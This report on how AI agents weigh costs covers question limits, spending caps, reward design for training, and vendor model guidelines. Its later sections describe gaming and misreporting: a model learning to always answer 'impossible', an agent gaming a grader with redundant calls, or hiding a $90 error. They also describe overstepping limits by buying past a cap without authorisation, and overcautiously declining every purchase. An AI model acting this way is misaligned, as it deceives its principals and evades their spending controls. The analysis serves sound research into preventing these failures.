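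| Questions allowed | Attention saved | Points lost | Share kept of the benefit from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score under these limits, but this overstates how well the limits work, because agents could earn much of the score without asking anything. The last column, which is more informative, shows that each unit of attention past the three-question limit added only about 1.8 points, roughly half the usual return. A manager reordering printer paper would probably accept the limit, while someone planning a wedding might prefer to answer more questions.

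Telling agents to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the user's attention, and the adapted value-of-information method saved none. Agents that checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% under the same limits and scored almost as well.

Some models made much better use of their questions than others, so the same limit won't suit every model. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

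Asking too little can be a bigger problem than asking too much. On the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of the requirements that the shoppers had held back. An agent may never ask whether a shopper wants lactose-free milk, and a limit on questions can only make that more likely.

Exchanges that the task's rules required, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations, didn't count toward the limits. Spending approvals should be exempt too, because an agent that has used up its questions still needs permission to exceed its spending cap.

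### Limits outside the model

A hard limit on questions worked much better than an instruction, and the tests with the broken search tool had a similar result. The researchers wrote software that forced the agent to answer once it had judged five results in a row useless. Across a mix of working and failing searches, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50% to 60%. Stating the same rule in the prompt only partly worked. The agents already judged the results well but usually failed to act on their judgements, so the software did that for them. Doubling the budget didn't change the stopping point, because it depended on the evidence rather than the amount left.

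A fixed cap is cruder, but it works even when neither the agent nor an overseer recognises that a run is hopeless. All 15 attempts at one of Vats's tasks ended at a time limit or the $1 spending cap. Past results can show where to set the cap. In Vats's trial runs, no successful attempt cost more than 48 cents, so a 60-cent cap would have kept every success and ended the longest failures sooner. Harder tasks would need a higher cap.

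A hard stop can end a run one test short of a finished repair and waste everything spent so far. A firm can reduce that risk by setting a lower limit at which the agent pauses, saves its work and reports what remains. The principal or an approver can then compare the run with similar ones and decide whether to pay for more, up to the hard limit.

None of this detects underspending. If an agent with a $10 cap stops after $1, the cap has no effect, whether the answer is right or wrong. In EcoAgent-Bench, GPT-5.4 stayed well within its budget but didn't buy research that would have helped. A minimum spend wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent could reach it by rereading the same files.

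A firm could rerun a sample of the jobs its agent spent least on, this time spending more, and check whether the results improve. Suppose it spends an extra $3 on each of ten jobs, and three of them go from failure to a success worth $50. The extra $30 bought $150 of work, which is good evidence that the agent was stopping too soon. If none of the ten improves, the low spending was probably sensible.

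## Training and instructing AI agents to judge cost

Rerunning an agent's cheapest jobs can show that it stops too soon, but doesn't change how it behaves. For that, developers can train the underlying model or give it written instructions. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The simplest reward for an agent that spends money is:

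*reward* = *value of the result* − λ × *cost*

As in EcoAgent-Bench's formula, λ is the weight on each unit of cost, here one dollar.

### Why one fixed weight fails

Suppose an agent has to find out who owns an empty building and has time for only one paid search. It can buy a full report, which costs $40 and finds the owner 90% of the time, or a basic search, which costs $10 and finds the owner 70% of the time.

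| Option | Expected gain if the name is worth $100 | Expected gain if the name is worth $200 |
|---|---|---|
| A, full report | $90 − $40 = $50 | $180 − $40 = $140 |
| B, basic search | $70 − $10 = $60 | $140 − $10 = $130 |

The full report costs $30 more than the basic search and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it is worth buying only if the name is worth more than $150. The basic search is therefore better if the name is worth $100, and the full report is better if it is worth $200.

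Suppose the training gives one point for every success and deducts λ for every dollar spent. With λ at 0.01, a success counts as worth $100, so the agent learns to buy the basic search every time. With λ at 0.005, a success counts as worth $200, and the agent learns to buy the report every time. If half of all requests are worth $100 and half $200, always buying the same option gains an average of $95 per request, while buying the search for the $100 requests and the report for the $200 ones gains $100. No fixed λ can produce the extra $5, because the agent has to infer what a success is worth from the request, the deadline or what it knows about the principal. If it has no clues, asking the principal is worth up to $5 per request.

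The choice changes again if there is time for two searches. An agent that starts with the basic search and buys the report only if that search fails spends $22 on average. If the two searches fail independently, it succeeds 97% of the time, and this approach beats either option alone at both values. Training tasks therefore also need to vary whether an agent can still make a second attempt after a cheap first one.

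Timing can distort the reward too. In the simulated warehouse business that Lin and colleagues built to test cost prediction, goods ordered on one turn bring in revenue four to six turns later. The researchers left manufacturing and shipping costs out of the reward for each turn, because including them made the game mostly about short-term results. However, an agent trained on that reward would face no direct penalty for ordering too much, although the game does penalise overfull shops and negative cash balances.

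### Teaching a model to predict its costs

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict costs better. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on a box-pushing puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens. Like the larger models, it had to predict its remaining tokens as a range or answer "impossible". They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, and then reinforcement learning.

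Fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% when judging whether it could still finish. Half of the test cases were possible and half impossible, so a model that gave the same valid answer every time would have scored 50%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored well below that, which suggests part of the gain came from learning the answer format.

Estimating ranges was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. In one of the better runs, fine-tuning raised this to 37% and reinforcement learning to 47%, while the midpoint's typical error fell from 54% to 28%. Widening a range is an easy way to make it more likely to contain the true figure. When models were trained to allow 1,000 tokens on either side, their ranges contained the true figure about 90% of the time or more, but the midpoints were typically off by at least 170%.

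For cases where success was possible, the reward was:

1.8 × max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*) / *r*)

Here *L* and *H* are the ends of the range and *r* is the true number of tokens remaining. If 1,000 tokens remain, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 1.44, a range of 700 to 1,300 scores 0.72, and a range that excludes 1,000 scores 0. A correct answer of "impossible" scores 0.2.

When Lin and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. It did so because that answer was right in half of the cases and so received an average reward of 0.10, about five times the average for the untrained model's answers. The researchers had set the reward for "impossible" low to discourage this, but the model so rarely produced a good range that it had little chance to learn that good ranges received a larger reward. Similarly, a purchasing agent that receives a small reward for declining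 bad purchases and seldom makes a good one early in training may learn to decline every purchase, which would look like careful spending.

These results are little evidence of whether a model can judge purchases. An agent that knows exactly what both searches will cost still can't choose between them unless it knows what the owner's name is worth. The warehouse game comes closer, because the researchers trained the 7B model to predict spending in dollars, and its ranges contained the true figure 78.5% of the time. But spending in the game may be fairly regular, since projecting past spending forward in a straight line often did about as well as the larger models' estimates. The trained model was also forecasting spending in recorded runs, so it never chose what to buy.

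The skill didn't transfer well either. Models trained on the puzzle and tested on search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. In two of the three tests, none of their ranges contained the true figure.

### Training agents to shop

Two research teams at Alibaba, the Chinese online retail group, have trained small models to shop. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks from the catalogue of Lazada, a shopping site. The agent has to search long records of earlier conversations to find out what the customer likes. In half of the tasks it has to find one product, and in the other half a bundle that fits a budget and the terms of a voucher.

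The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate successful examples from GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that adds three scores, each worth up to one point:

- **Outcome:** the share of checks that the answer passes, covering relevance, the customer's preferences and, for bundles, the products and the budget
- **Tool use:** the share of results from each search or lookup that match the right conversations or products, averaged over all calls
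- **Format:** the share of formatting rules that the answer follows

For a bundle of three products with six preferences, the outcome score has 12 checks, and only one covers the budget. An agent could therefore score higher by exceeding the budget to satisfy two extra preferences, although the benchmark would count the result as a failure.

| Model | One product | Bundles | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
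| 4B model, untrained | 44% | 6% | 25.0% |
| After imitation | 72% | 31% | 51.5% |
| With reinforcement learning, without the tool score | 81% | 38% | 59.5% |
| With reinforcement learning and the tool score | 84% | 43% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5, not trained on these tasks | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |

The trained model almost matched GPT-5 overall but did much worse on bundles, the only tasks with a budget. Adding the tool score produced eight more successes in 200 test tasks, so some of that gain could be chance. It also reduced the average number of tool calls from 9.2 to 8.5 without an explicit penalty for each call, because irrelevant calls lower the average score.

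Penalizing every call might have done harm. Yu and colleagues examined 69 of GPT-5's failures, and in one of the two largest groups, the model had recommended products without checking their details. A heavy penalty for each lookup would give an agent even less reason to check.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, compared two rewards in a simulated shop with products from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Both multiply a score for choosing the right category by a score for the customer's other requirements. The loose reward averages those requirements, while the strict one multiplies them:

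*strict reward* = *category score* × *share of features matched* × *share of options matched* × *price test*

The price test is 1 if the product costs no more than the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer asks for a product with three features and a particular colour for up to CNY 50, and the agent finds one that matches all four but costs CNY 55. The loose reward is 0.8, because the product meets four of the five requirements, but the strict reward is 0.

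The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, bought a product that met every requirement.

| Setting | Untrained | Imitation only | Loose reward only | Strict reward only | Imitation, then strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 14.1% | 32.5% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
| Conversation | 6.5% | 29.3% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| Request with customer profile | 17.2% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
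| Conversation with customer profile | 13.6% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

The strict reward did better than the loose one in three settings and about the same in the fourth. Imitation followed by the strict reward did best in all four.

This training seems to have taught the model very little about price. On complete requests, the share of attempts that ended in a purchase within the limit rose from 56% to 86%, but the share that ended in any purchase rose from 61% to 97%. So about 92% of completed purchases were within the limit before training, and about 89% were after.

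Neither reward could have taught the agent how much to spend. A CNY 10 product and a CNY 49 product both pass a CNY 50 price test. For each request, annotators also checked that no similar product also fully met it, so the agent never had to choose between two suitable products at different prices. The feature score discourages choosing a cheap product that lacks a requested feature, but it doesn't reward durability unless the customer mentioned it.

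### Written rules and reminders

Written instructions can change an agent's spending without training. Liu and colleagues showed agents a running count of their budget with advice on how to use it. With a limit of ten searches and ten page visits, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and its cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. Without the count, the model needed a limit of 100 and 9.9 cents per question to reach 12.6%. At the lower limit, each extra correct answer cost about 64 cents, which could be worth paying for a legal question but not for a pub quiz. A count without advice did not help the coding agents that Ramp tested.

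Developers also write general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. According to the *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules for agents in September 2025, comparing an agent to a consultant who works within an agreed scope. The notes list no later update about agents' costs, though they include some small changes without describing them.

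The October 2025 text requires the agent and the user to agree on which goals the agent may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop to ask. It suggests recording this in a form with a field for the maximum cost. The agent may not go beyond the agreed scope, even when that seems best for the user. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the agent should tell the user and seek approval. For example, an agent with a $25 cap should tell the user about a $30 courier and get approval before booking it.

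In one of the document's examples, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London but gives no budget. Before booking, the agent proposes total spending authority of $4,000, states its assumption that the user prefers nonstop flights, and asks for corrections. This settles the most important questions at once. The document also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything.

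The rules are less definite about how much of the $4,000 to spend, and largely leave that to the agent's judgement. They classify purchases as side effects, along with sent emails and deleted files, which the agent should keep to a minimum and in proportion to the goal. An agent that minimised spending without considering the goal might book the cheapest hotel near the meetings, even if it was too noisy to sleep in. The form has a field for a maximum cost but none for a target. If the right balance of cost, speed and quality is unclear, the agent should ask about it when agreeing the scope, if practical, and otherwise make reasonable assumptions. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

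The same document forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In its example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model explains that the free plan may be enough. The rule addresses the conflict of interest over running costs.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the document during training to critique and revise its own responses. A company spokesperson said that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to exercise good judgement in new situations. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

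Principles are a good way to guide an agent's thrift, because no short rule can specify when it is worth paying $40 to search for a building's owner. They work less well for spending caps, because a principal can check in advance that software will block a payment above $25 but can't check an agent's judgement in the same way. OpenAI's document combines a strict limit with judgement below it, which seems the better arrangement for spending.

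### A proposed training set

The training experiments and the failures in earlier tests suggest a design that might improve training, though it is untested. The design starts with requests that look alike but have different right answers, so that the agent can't succeed by always choosing the cheap option or the expensive one. The search for the building's owner can supply several such requests, assuming that a question normally takes $2 worth of the principal's attention.

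| Situation | Best action |
|---|---|
| The name is worth $100 | Buy the basic search |
| The name is worth $200 | Buy the full report |
| The name is worth $8 | Buy neither, and explain why |
| The name is worth $200, and the cap is $25 | Ask for another $15 |
| The name is equally likely to be worth $100 or $200 | Ask which |
| The same, but an interruption would cost $50 | Buy either, and state the assumption |
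| The name is worth $100, and $40 of prepaid credit with no other use expires today | Buy the full report |

Some requests should state the value, and others should only give clues to it, such as the size of the deal that depends on finding the owner. The training set should also mix caps, targets, ranges, grants and requests with no figure. If every budget in training were a cap, the agent might learn that spending less is always acceptable. For targets, the right answers should come from people who set their own budgets and then compared real products.

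Training tasks shouldn't contain irrelevant details that reveal the right answer. When Wu and colleagues tested whether agents could choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, they gave every task of that type the same budget so that agents couldn't infer the answer from its size. They also checked the answers by experiment, counting a task as suitable for the cheap model only if a small model solved it in all three attempts, and as needing the expensive model only if the small one failed all three times and the stronger one usually succeeded. Developers could check training tasks the same way. They could measure progress by an agent's results on tasks that reward spending or on tasks that reward saving, whichever are worse.

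A suitable reward might be:

*reward* = *value to this principal* − *whole-life cost* − *running costs* − *cost of questions*

The value would vary by task, and the training program would set it before the agent started. This reward gives credit for useful questions, because they lead to better purchases, but it also subtracts an amount for the attention they take from the principal.

The formula needs a separate rule about authority. In the case with a $25 cap and a name worth $200, suppose there is an 80% chance that the principal would approve the extra $15. Asking is then worth $136 on average (80% of $140 plus 20% of $130, minus the $2 cost of asking). Buying the report without asking is worth $140, so the agent would earn $4 more by ignoring the cap. An unauthorised purchase should therefore earn nothing, however good the result, and a request for more money should carry only its ordinary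 cost.

The program should score honest reporting separately. It should take the amount spent from the payment records, then check whether the agent's report matches. If it relied on the report instead, an agent could improve its score by leaving out a $90 mistake. When the program uses the records, the mistake counts against the agent whether or not the agent reports it, and hiding it also loses the points for accuracy.

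### How an agent could game the grader

Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns a high score, even if it exploits grading mistakes. In EcoAgent-Bench, a human reviewer agreed with the AI judge on 91.7% of 96 answers, and in all eight disagreements the judge had accepted an answer that the reviewer rejected. A few such errors have a limited effect on a test, but an agent trained with the judge could learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

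A narrow measure can also make a failed run look successful. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs without fine-tuning, the model learned to give single numbers where the task required ranges. It told possible cases from impossible ones 90.5% of the time, but none of its ranges were valid. Similarly, a purchasing agent judged only on staying within budget could get a perfect score by buying nothing.

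A model can also raise an average score by making unnecessary calls. Under Yu and colleagues' tool score, a search that returns ten products, one of them right, earns 0.1, and a lookup of the right product earns 1, for an average of 0.55. Looking up the same product again would waste money but raise the average to 0.70. The trained model made fewer calls overall, so there is no sign that it learned to do this, but a stronger model might. Charging roughly the real price for each call would remove the incentive.

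A grader that rewards savings compared with the list price would encourage an agent to choose products with inflated list prices. One that accepts the agent's estimate of the stakes would encourage the agent to describe every purchase as urgent. Later costs are harder to include in the score, because a cheap kettle may fail long after the training program has scored the purchase. Developers could simulate those costs from repair and return records, and have people check a sample of the highest-scoring purchases for tricks the program missed.

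### Do preferences about money transfer?

An agent trained on one group's choices may learn how much that group values money and apply it to everyone. Suppose a direct flight costs $90 more than a connecting one and saves three hours, which works out to $30 an hour. That is worth paying for someone who values an hour at $60, but not for someone who values it at $20. A model that has learned that direct flights are worth the extra money would serve only the first traveller. The model would be more useful if it learned how to find out what the time is worth to each person.

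A customer profile may help, but agents can misread it. The profiles in ShopSimulator include age, favourite brands and usual level of spending. When Wang and colleagues classified Claude Sonnet 4's personalisation errors, 56% involved ignoring part of the profile, and 36% involved reading too much into it. Someone who buys expensive headphones may still want the cheapest phone cable. Reinforcement learning reduced these errors much more than imitation did. However, an AI model had drafted the profiles to fit products that the researchers had already chosen, so the profiles are more consistent than real customers are.

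Missing information may matter as much as poor judgement. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the past conversations that contained the customer's preferences, its success rate rose from 64.5% to 79%, and from 54% to 73% on bundles. In another test, a simulated customer told GPT-5 only whether its list of the customer's preferences contained a mistake or an omission, which raised its overall success rate to 68.5%. An agent that shows a new principal its assumptions about price and quality could get a similar correction in one short reply.

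Developers can test whether an agent's judgment of cost transfers to new principals by leaving some principals out of the training data. They could then give the agent the same request, with the same shops and prices, for two of the principals left out, such as a student with $60 left for the month and a company that loses $500 if a part arrives late. If the agent buys the same delivery for both, it has probably learned one group's spending habits.
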